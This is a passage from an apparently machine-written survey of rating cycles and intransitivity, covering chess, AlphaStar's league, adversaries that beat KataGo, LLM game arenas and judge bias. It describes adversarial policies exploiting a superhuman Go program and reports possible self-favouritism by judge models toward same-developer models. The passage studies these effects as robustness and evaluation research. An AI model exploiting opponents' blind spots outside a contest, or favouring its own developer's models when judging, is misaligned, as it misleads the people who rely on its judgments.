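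Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many chess players get stuck between 1300 and 1700 because they meet so many styles that counter their own. But a rating band averages the results of many people, which hides their individual styles, so a cycle among three bands doesn't show that any three players form a cycle.

Luck could also produce many of these cycles. The Lichess tables used a sample of 120,000 games a month, or 1.44 million a year, and neighbouring bands are almost equally strong. If two bands are five rating points apart, the formula predicts a score of 50.7% for the stronger one. That lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 19,000 games between them.

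Filling the gaps with Elo predictions could affect where the peak in cycles appears. These predictions are always transitive, so filled-in results can't form a cycle by themselves, and gaps are most likely at ratings where few people play. This bias would produce a peak at the ratings where most people play, which is where the peak appears. Running the simulation test described earlier with the same gaps would show how much of the peak comes from luck and the filling method.

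### A consistent order with misleading gaps

Bertrand and colleagues kept individual players separate in their analysis of 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They fitted the single-term model described earlier to each set. This model produces either a consistent order or a cycle that includes every player.

When the data included only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the model produced a consistent order. StarCraft II looked less transitive even with more than 200 games per pair. This supports the common view that chess has fewer cycles than StarCraft II, but it doesn't show that chess has none. A single term captures only the largest pattern in the results, so smaller cycles could remain. The chess data also came from strong players, among whom the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles.

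When the order is consistent, the model gives each player a strength s and a positive number v that Bertrand and colleagues call consistency:

log odds that i beats j = vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The stronger player is always the favourite. A more consistent player is more likely to beat weaker players and to lose to stronger ones. Elo is the special case in which every player has the same consistency.

The values below exactly reproduce the earlier example in which A took 55 points out of 100 against both B and C, B took 95 against C, and Elo wrongly put B first:

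| Player | Elo rating | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1026 | 2 | 0.08 |
| B | 1103 | 1 | 2.43 |
| C | 871 | 0 | 1.21 |

A is the strongest but has very low consistency, so all its contests are close to even. Elo can't represent such a player. Many other values fit these three results equally well, so the example shows what the model can represent but doesn't test it.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their model by hiding a fifth of the results in the tables from the spinning-top study and some artificial games. On average, the model predicted the hidden results better than Elo, and better than multidimensional Elo despite using fewer numbers per player. The gains were largest in games with many cycles, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker.

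### Cycles in AlphaStar's training league

Cycles can also stop a program from improving. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. Players build armies from many types of unit, and an army that beats one opponent may lose to another. A program that practises only against its latest version can learn to beat strategy A with B, then B with C, then C with A again, without improving overall.

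To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a league. The main agents spent 35% of their training on self-play and 50% on games against past players, with more games against those that were hardest to beat. The other 15% went to opponents they could no longer beat and to agents called exploiters. Some exploiters were trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and others to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Over 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 players.

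A simplified experiment compared four ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows an agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

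The agent trained by pure self-play was rated within 21 points of the top-rated agent, a gap that predicts a 47% score against it. But the self-play agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its own earlier versions, and its rating barely reflected this weakness.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore also measured how well whole populations did against each other. Each population uses the mixture of its agents that does best against the other, so a weakness shared by all its agents lowers its score. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the league's score on this measure from 6% to 62%, and the main agents' Elo rating from 1540 to 1824. A plain average over hundreds of opponents can hide a weakness that only a few of them exploit.

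They also tracked the equilibrium mixture of all the players in the league. Most of the weight stayed on recent agents, whereas old agents would have kept returning to the mixture if training had cycled. One agent that entered on day 20 dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. In January 2019, DeepMind (2019) had described using such a mixture, instead of one best agent, for matches against professional players.

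These measurements cover only strategies the league discovered. AlphaStar also played on the game's public server, where it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It used anonymous accounts, so its opponents didn't know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games didn't directly measure whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Weak players that beat KataGo

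Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested for this kind of weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned from repeated games against KataGo, which stayed fixed. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

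The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used no search. It exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too early. With a simple restriction on when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the modified version. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

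The attack also works when KataGo searches deeply, which is measured in visits per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players by the researchers' estimate, but the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

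KataGo beats the best humans, both adversaries beat KataGo, and human amateurs beat both adversaries, so the results form a cycle that includes players from amateur to superhuman strength. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern deliberately, because a program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness rather than just being better at Go.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" presents an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs as evidence against the claim that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. The result shows that superhuman strength doesn't protect a player from cycles. It is compatible with a narrow top in the strict sense, because KataGo's play is far from perfect in these positions. It also shows how much the measured shape depends on which players are in the sample. If the pool contained only KataGo,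 an amateur and the adversary, and the amateur always beat the adversary, Nash clustering would put all three in one cluster.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training against the improved program, it won 47% at 4,096 visits.

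In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. They then ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist it. Finally, they trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design caused its weakness.

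All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The table shows some of the results. Two of its figures come from the researchers' web pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| Target | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
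| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary was effective only when KataGo searched relatively little, and none of these adversaries matched the original's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits. But resistance to known attacks was a poor predictor of resistance to new ones. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but new attacks still succeeded, and most of those were variations on the ring.

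The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training against an opponent with the same blind spot does little to correct it.

### Ratings and specialised opponents

A rating can almost completely hide an opponent like the KataGo adversary. Suppose model K scores 90% against each of 18 evenly matched models, which gives it a lead of 382 Elo points over them. A specialist, X, then joins the pool. It scores 97% against K but only 10% against each of the others. If every pair plays equally often, the best fit is:

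| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| K | 1298 |
| Each of the 18 others | 1000 |
| X | 702 |

K's lead over the other models falls by 84 points, but K still ranks first and X ranks last. Based on the ratings, K should score 97% against X, but it actually scores 3%. Comparing individual results with the predictions would reveal the problem immediately, but only because X is in the pool.

Even a perfect test for cycles can't find one that depends on an adversary that doesn't exist yet. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's rating was a reasonable summary of its results against ordinary opponents, who were trying to play good Go, but it couldn't predict the result against an opponent trained only to beat KataGo.

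To measure this second kind of strength, someone has to search for an effective opponent, and the result depends on how hard they search. A successful attack shows only the minimum extent to which a model can be exploited, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### What may carry over to question-setting

Applying these findings to question-setting is an inference, because no setter in the contests described earlier was trained to beat one particular opponent. The finding most likely to carry over is that models can be ranked consistently even when the gaps between their ratings are misleading. This follows from setting and answering being separate abilities, without the evidence from games.

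Weaknesses may be easier to exploit by setting questions than by playing Go. A setter can ask directly about a topic the answerer is weak on, and the answerer can't change the subject, whereas a Go player has to steer the game towards a position the opponent misjudges, and the opponent can interfere at every move. The setter's main constraint is that it must write a valid question and supply a correct answer.

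How much setters can adapt to an opponent depends on the format. In MathDuels, each model writes one set of problems for all its opponents, so it can't target any of them individually. The Token Games lets both models see the duel's earlier puzzles and results, but each model sets only seven puzzles per duel. This gives a setter very little information compared with what the KataGo adversaries got in training.

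But exploiting a weakness may not always require extensive training. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a program. A language model with a record of its opponent's past failures might similarly find a weak topic without new training.

Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they may share many weaknesses. Cycles require weaknesses that differ between models, because a question that exploits a weakness common to every model helps the model that asks it against every opponent. A model with the same weakness may also get its own question wrong.

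Go programs have both shared and individual weaknesses. People have used ring attacks to beat several separately developed programs. But the adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. All three programs shared the general weakness, but the adversary's way of exploiting it worked much better on KataGo. Language models could likewise share a weak topic but fail on different questions about it.

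The argument that the strongest players form few cycles applies to question-setting only when models are nearly perfect. Under the rules of The Token Games, a model that solved every valid puzzle and never set an invalid one couldn't lose a duel, so it couldn't be part of a cycle. GPT-5.4 came close to solving every valid puzzle but still set some invalid ones. Weaker models could form many more cycles, and so could the best models if setters learned to write harder questions.

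Organisers could test for cycles by giving a setter a target's past answers, or training it against that target, and then entering it against the whole pool. If it improved against every opponent, it would have become a better setter overall. If it beat the target but lost to models that the target beats, the results would form a cycle like the one the KataGo adversary produced.

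## Evidence from language models playing games against each other

Unlike a Go or StarCraft program, a language model can play many games, so contests between language models show how well one rating can sum up results across games. The largest such study produced a precise overall ranking, but the order of the models changes a great deal from game to game. The study's method of choosing pairings also makes cycles hard to find.

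### One rating from ten games

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests. By November 11, 2026, Game Arena had results for 39 models from 147,015 episodes, each a complete match (100 hands in poker).

Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, where each player tries to connect all its pieces. In Dark Hex, players try to link two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones. The others are poker, Bargaining, and two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, in which each team consists of two copies of the same model.

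Every episode counts as a win, a draw or a loss, and all of them go into a single Bradley-Terry fit. Poker has 29,932 episodes and chess has 8,838, so the fit weights each episode to give every game the same total influence.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). The lowest rating is 78. The 95% intervals are only about 14 points wide on average.

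Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that this leaderboard assumes one transitive strength can summarise a model's performance across games. The narrow intervals don't support that assumption, because they measure only how much chance could have moved the ratings.

### Different games, different orders

The study also rates the models separately in each game, which allows a partial test. Claude Fable 5.2, third overall, is first in Dots and Boxes, eighth in chess, 12th in Dark Hex and 15th in Coin Game.

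Gemini 4 Carbon is an even clearer case. It played nine games and came first in six and second in two, but in Dots and Boxes it came last of 39 models, 907 points behind Fable 5.2. Carbon's expected score against Fable 5.2 is 60% based on the overall ratings and less than 1% based on the Dots and Boxes ratings. A result this extreme might come from a technical problem instead of weak play. Carbon used an average of 46,326 tokens (word fragments) per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model.

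The chess and checkers rankings of all 39 models have a rank correlation of 0.66. The correlation between chess and poker is only 0.34 among the 28 models that played both. Many poker ratings are close together, so luck accounts for some of the disagreement, but it does not explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and last in poker.

Two models with nearly equal overall ratings can have opposite strengths. When the pool had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243.3. Their games against each other went as follows:

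| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All games | 170 | 39 | 169 |

Opus 5 took 189.5 of the 378 points, or about half. But the even total depends on poker, which supplied more than half of the episodes. If each type of game counts equally, Opus 5 averages 59%. Neither figure helps predict the result of a chess or checkers game between the two models.

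Differences like these can create a cycle across games even if every single game has a consistent order. The separate ratings contain an example:

| Game | GPT-6 Sol | Grok 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1010 | 844 | 785 |
| Checkers | 933 | 881 | 973 |
| Four in a Row | 332 | 466 | 403 |
| Dots and Boxes | 337 | 430 | 569 |
| Lines of Action | 435 | 570 | 338 |
| Dark Hex | 212 | 224 | 242 |
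| Bargaining | 206 | 163 | 243 |
| Coin Game | 438 | 382 | 200 |
| Word Association | 313 | 252 | 101 |

GPT-6 Sol is ahead of Grok 4.7 in five of the nine games, Grok 4.7 is ahead of Sonnet 5.5 in five, and Sonnet 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Sol in five. If the model that is ahead in more games wins the pairing, the three models form a cycle.

This cycle may be due to luck, because some of the leads that decide it are small, such as Sonnet 5.5's 30 points over GPT-6 Sol in Dark Hex, and a search through thousands of triples will turn up some cycles by chance. The cycle also disappears if the winner is the model with the higher average score across the games. Based on the ratings in each game, GPT-6 Sol would average about 55% against Sonnet 5.5, because its leads in chess, Coin Game and Word Association are so large. Whether the overall results contain a cycle can therefore depend on how the organisers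 combine the games.

The rating gaps between models are stronger evidence against the idea that each model has a single strength across all games. In an individual game, two models' ratings differ by 235 points on average, which corresponds to an expected score of 79% for the stronger model. On the overall scale, the average difference is only 92 points, which corresponds to 63%, partly because a model's lead in one game cancels its deficit in another.

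Plomecka and colleagues also tried six other ways of combining the games, including averaging each model's ranks and giving every pair of models equal weight. They compared the resulting orders with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, so each alternative reversed 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. Leaving out any one game gave values between 0.93 and 0.97.

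The overall order therefore depends little on the rating method. But all seven methods reduce the same results to one number per model, so they could agree closely even if many triples formed cycles. The separate ratings for each game can show disagreement between games, but they can't show a cycle within a game because each set comes from its own Bradley-Terry fit. Testing for such cycles would require the head-to-head results of every pair of models.

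### Ratings that moved as the pool grew

GPT-5.5 led the 23-model leaderboard with a rating of 310.6. After the pool grew to 39 models, it was fifth with 283.6. Four new models placed above it, which explains its lower rank but not its 27-point drop in rating.

New software doesn't explain the loss either. The organisers re-ran eight older models with an updated harness, the program that presents the game to a model and passes on its moves. The ratings of all eight rose by 21 to 101 points. GPT-5.5 was instead among 15 models that kept their old entries, and the organisers fixed that group's average rating to make the two leaderboards comparable.

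GPT-5.5 fell relative to other models that hadn't changed. The fall is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the highest and lowest rated of the 15 models, shrank from 248 points to 202. The order of the 15 barely changed, and only two of the 105 pairs reversed.

Gaps between old models can shift like this when results aren't additive. The study doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's fall came from the new models, the re-run models or the changed mix of pairings.

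One of its simulations shows that the mix of pairings can matter this much. Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and added it back, simulating its results from the fitted ratings for each game. The three highest-rated models ended 61 to 71 points below their full-data ratings. Replacing the random results with expected scores changed the final ratings by at most 2.5 points, so luck wasn't responsible. The simulated schedule gave lopsided pairings fewer episodes than the real schedule did, so more of the returning model's record came from close contests, which pulled its rating towards the middle.

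A rating can also depend on software. Among the eight re-run models, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points with the new harness, more than the gap between first and third place on the current leaderboard, although the model hadn't changed.

### The advantage of moving first

In some games, a player's seat affects its chance of winning. Plomecka and colleagues report that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 Dark Hex games. Between two equal players, that advantage equals an 82-point rating lead.

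An unbalanced schedule can turn this role effect into a false cycle. Suppose three identical models play Dark Hex, with A always moving first against B, B against C, and C against A. Each would beat the next 61.6% of the time, and more games would make the cycle look more certain.

Game Arena prevents this by mirroring episodes. Each pair plays two episodes from the same random starting conditions, such as the same cards, and swaps seats between them. If a pair has played only one of the two, the scheduler keeps the other on its list even when it counts the pairing as settled.

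Mirroring also removes some luck, because both models get the same good and bad starts. Treating mirrored episodes as linked made the uncertainty intervals 12% narrower in Bargaining and 10% narrower in poker.

When seats are balanced, two identical models have equal expected scores. Models may still differ in how well they play each seat, but the two-strength model from question-setting also describes this case, and it produces no cycles when both seats count equally.

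The rating gaps can still be misleading. Suppose moving first adds 400 points to a model's advantage and moving second subtracts 400. A model that is 200 points stronger then scores 97% when it moves first and 24% when it moves second. Its average score is about 60%, which would normally indicate a lead of only 74 points. In Four in a Row, the first player can always force a win, so two perfect players would split every mirrored pair, each winning the game it starts.

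### A scheduler that assumes there are no cycles

Game Arena gave fewer episodes to pairings whose outcome already seemed clear. This used 62% fewer episodes than the 384,200 needed to play every pairing up to its limit, and cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

Every few minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results in one game. For each pair, it divides the rating gap by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence q that it knows which model is stronger. Up to q = 0.95, the pair keeps its full target number of episodes. Above that, the share it keeps is

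1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³

This gives 78% of the target at q = 0.98, 49% at 0.99 and 0% at 1. Models within 40 points of each other used 96% of their allowance, while those at least 500 points apart used 16%.

But this confidence comes mostly from results against other opponents. If A regularly beats B and B regularly beats C, the fitted model assigns a high probability to A being stronger than C after very few games between A and C. If the three form a cycle, with C usually beating A, that inference is wrong, and the scheduler has already stopped collecting the games that would correct it.

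Surprising results between A and C wouldn't necessarily make the scheduler resume pairing them. The rating calculation gives their games no special weight, so two wins for C would barely move ratings based on hundreds of other episodes. The scheduler would be especially likely to miss a specialist like the KataGo adversary, because the fitted ratings can put it hundreds of points below the one strong player it beats.

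Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on simulated tournaments with 10 to 50 models. It recovered the true order with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. But the simulations drew every result from a Bradley-Terry model. Some versions added draws or an advantage for moving first, but each AI model still had a single strength, so any cycles arose by chance.

They also replayed the scheduler on a real chess tournament in which 18 models had played 40 games per pair. Using 24% of the games, it produced nearly the same ranking as the full record, with a tau of 0.98. The real results could include cycles, but the test compares two Bradley-Terry rankings, and neither would show a cycle.

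The full chess record would be a good place to look for cycles because all 816 triples of models are complete. With 40 games per pair, a model would need to score about 66% for its lead to reach twice the standard error, so only strong cycles would be distinguishable from chance.

*GENSTRAT* (2026), which rates 12 models on 50 games, has even fewer pairings for its newest entrants, which met only one to three opponents in each game. In one game, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each faced only GPT-5.4. Both finished level with it, so all three models received identical ratings. Astra and Flash never played each other in that game, so rating them equally assumes transitivity without testing it.

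### Loops in Qi Town

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, did look for cycles. They ran 2,850 matches between 20 models on their platform, Qi Town, with every pair playing each of five games three times. The games were chess, Reversi, tic-tac-toe, Gomoku (where players try to place five stones in a row) and Free-Style (where the two models agree on the rules before they play).

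For each game, they drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three series to the loser, with no arrow for a draw. They then searched for loops of any length.

| Game | Loops found | Models in the largest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 93 | 17 |
| Free-Style | 93 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model's skill doesn't carry over reliably from one opponent to another. But they don't compare their results with what chance would produce, and three games are too few to establish which of two similar models is better.

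The size of the largest loop is a particularly poor measure of intransitivity. If 20 models were perfectly ordered except that the last beat the first, the largest loop would contain all 20, but only 18 of the 1,140 triples would be circular.

Gomoku had no draws, so its published totals allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the loops. Applying the formula for circular triads to each model's average number of wins gives at most about 105 triads per round robin, compared with 285 if coin tosses had decided every game. If the results followed a Bradley-Terry model with the same totals, luck alone would produce roughly 80. Most of the loops could therefore be due to chance, though real cycles may account for some.

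Moving first may have added more. Because each pair met three times, one model had to move first at least twice. With a first-move advantage as large as in Dark Hex, a model that moved first twice would win the series against an identical model 56% of the time.

The small number of loops in chess isn't good evidence of consistency either. Most of the games were draws, which left fewer arrows that could form a loop.

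### Ratings for separate roles

Some games require different skills from each side. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. They must deceive the villagers to eliminate them, while the villagers must detect the deception to work out who the werewolves are.

In one round robin, each pair of models played ten matches, with one model controlling both werewolves and the other all four villagers. The organisers calculated separate Elo ratings for the two roles. GPT-5 led in both, with 1508 as a werewolf, but the order below it depended on the role:

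| Model | As werewolf | As villager |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 1242 | 1219 |
| Kimi K2, September version | 1172 | 1162 |
| Kimi K2, original | 1168 | 1091 |
| Grok 4 | 1134 | 1312 |

Grok 4 is the worst of these four as a werewolf and the best as a villager. Each rating is based on only a few dozen matches, so its standard error is very roughly 60 points. The original Kimi K2's 34-point lead over Grok 4 as a werewolf could easily be luck, but Grok 4's 221-point lead as a villager is less likely to be.

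Game Arena also has a Werewolf leaderboard, which is not part of the ten-game study. It ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating", whereas the chess leaderboard uses Elo. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains that success in Werewolf requires playing on both sides.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) measured role effects in a competition with 944 entries from 76 teams by comparing each entry's win rate in a role with its average across roles. In Codenames, a word-association game for two teams, no role had a consistent advantage. In Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf, entries did consistently better as mafia, the side that knows who everyone is. One team's changes to its system raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%.

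An entry that happened to play mafia more often would therefore look stronger than it was. Giving every entry the same mix of roles fixes this, but the rating still averages two abilities. *MINDGAMES* recommends reporting results by role alongside the total.

The Secret Mafia ratings have a more basic problem, similar to the effect of invalid puzzles in The Token Games. The top-ranked entry among the smaller models made an error, such as an illegal move, in only four of its 130 final-stage games. At least one opponent made an error in 129 of the 130, and an opponent's fatal error ended 61 early. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game.

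*MINDGAMES* therefore treats the Secret Mafia ranking mainly as a measure of surviving other models' mistakes. It suggests interpreting rankings the same way for any game where more than about 30% of matches contain an error and failed matches typically end before the halfway point.

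## Judges, changing opponents and drifting scales

A model's rating can change even when the model hasn't, because a new judge marks more harshly, stronger opponents join the pool, or the organisers pair models differently. Some of these changes move every rating by the same amount and do little harm, while others reorder the leaderboard.

### A judge that is equally strict with everyone

In the two-strength model, setter i stumps answerer j with probability σ(sᵢ − aⱼ). Judges differ in how readily they accept an answer, so let c be the judge's severity:

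P(i stumps j) = σ(sᵢ − aⱼ + c)

In a balanced duel, i outscores j exactly when sᵢ − aⱼ + c is greater than sⱼ − aᵢ + c. The two c's cancel, leaving the earlier condition that i's total, s + a, exceeds j's. A judge that is equally harsh to everyone therefore can't change the favourite in any balanced duel.

It can still change the leaderboard, because severity affects the size of the margins. In the earlier example, A led B, a strong answerer, by 0.38 and C, a strong setter, by 0.10, while B and C were level. With a judge so lenient that a 50% stump rate falls to 12% (c = −2), the two margins swap, and A leads B by 0.10 and C by 0.38. B and C are still level head to head, but the best fit, which had placed C about 16 points above B, now places B 16 points above C.

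A judge may also make random mistakes. Suppose it fails a share f of correct answers and passes a share g of wrong ones. If the true stump rate is p, the recorded rate is f + (1 − f − g)p. Every margin shrinks to 1 − f − g times its true size, so the favourites stay the same as long as f + g is less than 1.

Both results apply only to the marking of answers. When a setter loses a point for an invalid question, as in The Token Games, a stricter standard of validity hurts the models that write the most borderline questions. This can change the ranking even though the same standard applies to every model.

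### A judge that favours one model

Now let the judge be lenient towards particular answerers, by an amount bⱼ for model j:

P(i stumps j) = σ(sᵢ − aⱼ − bⱼ + c)

Only the sum of aⱼ and bⱼ affects the results, so if a judge is lenient towards j, j's record looks the same as a better answerer's, and running more contests can't distinguish the two. If the judge passes one in ten of j's wrong answers and j solves 80% of its questions, j appears to solve 82%, which raises its rating by about 23 points. Similarly, a judge that trusts a setter's wrong answer key makes the setter appear better at setting questions than it is.

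A second judge marking the same answers can expose favouritism that the two judges don't share. If the first judge passes more of model j's answers than the second does, after allowing for how strict each is with the other models, at least one of them is treating j differently from the other models. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it can't detect a bias common to both.

Examination boards have the same difficulty with human markers. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989, gives each marker a severity of its own:

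log odds of a correct mark = ability − difficulty − severity

Markers have to mark some of the same scripts, or be linked through other markers who do, because otherwise exam boards cannot tell whether low marks come from a harsh marker or a weak group of candidates. Markers can also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient over a marking season. Boards check for this by mixing in scripts that senior examiners have already marked. Organisers of AI contests could do the same with stored answers whenever a developer updates the judge model.

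### Judges whose preferences form cycles

A judge that chooses the better of two answers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to open-ended instructions. They measured how often the judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent on a single instruction, using four sets of three models.

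With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles occurred 4% to 8.5% of the time, most often when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred 21% to 23% of the time for every set of three models. Picking winners at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely distinguishing the answers.

Much of this comes from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Averaging over both orders removes the bias but leaves a judge this biased close to 50–50, where small fluctuations decide the result. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders reduced inconsistency by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. Some cycles remained even where position changed none of the three preferences.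 Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles.

The inconsistencies mostly averaged out over the whole set of instructions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, though a few appeared when it judged each pair once in a random order. The gaps between the models still weren't additive. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level head to head, but GPT-4-Turbo scored 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o scored 68%. When the researchers ranked the models by their scores against a single baseline, only 20% kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models was the baseline.

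Question-setting contests mostly avoid this problem. A judge that marks answers to a shared set of questions right or wrong gives each model a total. Totals can't form a cycle, though the judge's mistakes can still make them wrong.

*Can LLMs Rank?* separates a judge's consistency within one run from its repeatability between runs. Three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, judged which of two households needed housing more urgently, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings in all four datasets but had the most cycles in three of them, while Llama had the fewest cycles in all four. A repeatable ranking is therefore poor evidence that the judgments behind it are consistent with one another.

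The paper also reports that the share of circular triads stayed constant as the number of cases grew, whereas it falls as a Bradley-Terry ladder gets longer. The share would have stayed constant on average even for a judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because the smaller sets were random subsets of the full one, and a random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the full set.

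### When contestants mark each other

In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used no separate judge. Each of eight models wrote a question and a reference answer, the other seven answered it, and every model marked all the answers except its own. The contest covered mathematics, where the models ranked the answers, and programming, where they gave marks out of 100. Each subject had five runs of eight questions.

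The programming marks show what can happen when organisers replace a judge with another model from the same developer. Both DeepSeek models marked the same answers:

| Answerer | Average mark from DeepSeek V3 | Average mark from DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.4 | 60.6 |
| o3-mini | 80.8 | 65.5 |
| o1 | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1 | 48.0 |

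R1 gives lower scores than V3, but the gap varies by model. It gives Gemini 2 points less and GPT-4.1 21 points less, which reverses the order of the three OpenAI models. Each average covers only 35 answers, so chance variation in the marking may account for part of the difference. A single severity value for each judge would still describe these two poorly.

The ban on marking one's own answers is meant to prevent self-preference, but it creates another bias. R1 was the harshest of the eight judges, and it was the only model whose answers R1 did not mark. On average marks it finished third with 77.9, ahead of GPT-4.1 (76.6) and o1 (76.3). Fitting one effect for each answerer and one for each judge, as the many-facet model does, moves R1 down to fifth with 76.2, behind GPT-4.1 (77.0) and o1 (76.3). These gaps are well within the margin of error, but a harsh judge always gains from this rule.

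Guo and colleagues also looked for favouritism among models from the same developer. OpenAI's three models gave each other an average of 79.9 and other models 70.9, a difference of 9 points. For the two DeepSeek models the difference was under 1 point. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models may simply have given better answers. In the published marks, the five judges from other developers also scored OpenAI's models higher than the rest, by 7.0 points, which leaves about 2 points that could be favouritism. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 2.6 points, because other judges scored its models slightly below the rest, so the contrast between the two developers disappears.

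Severity may also come from the marking criteria attached to each question. The programming questions that drew the lowest marks came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max, the two worst answerers. Their questions may have been hard, but each model also wrote the marking criteria for its own question, and harsh criteria lower marks just as hard questions do.

In mathematics, two runs agreed on about 71% of the four best models. Guo and colleagues describe this as high stability, but two random lists of four out of eight would agree on 50% on average.

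### Contests where changing the judge hardly mattered

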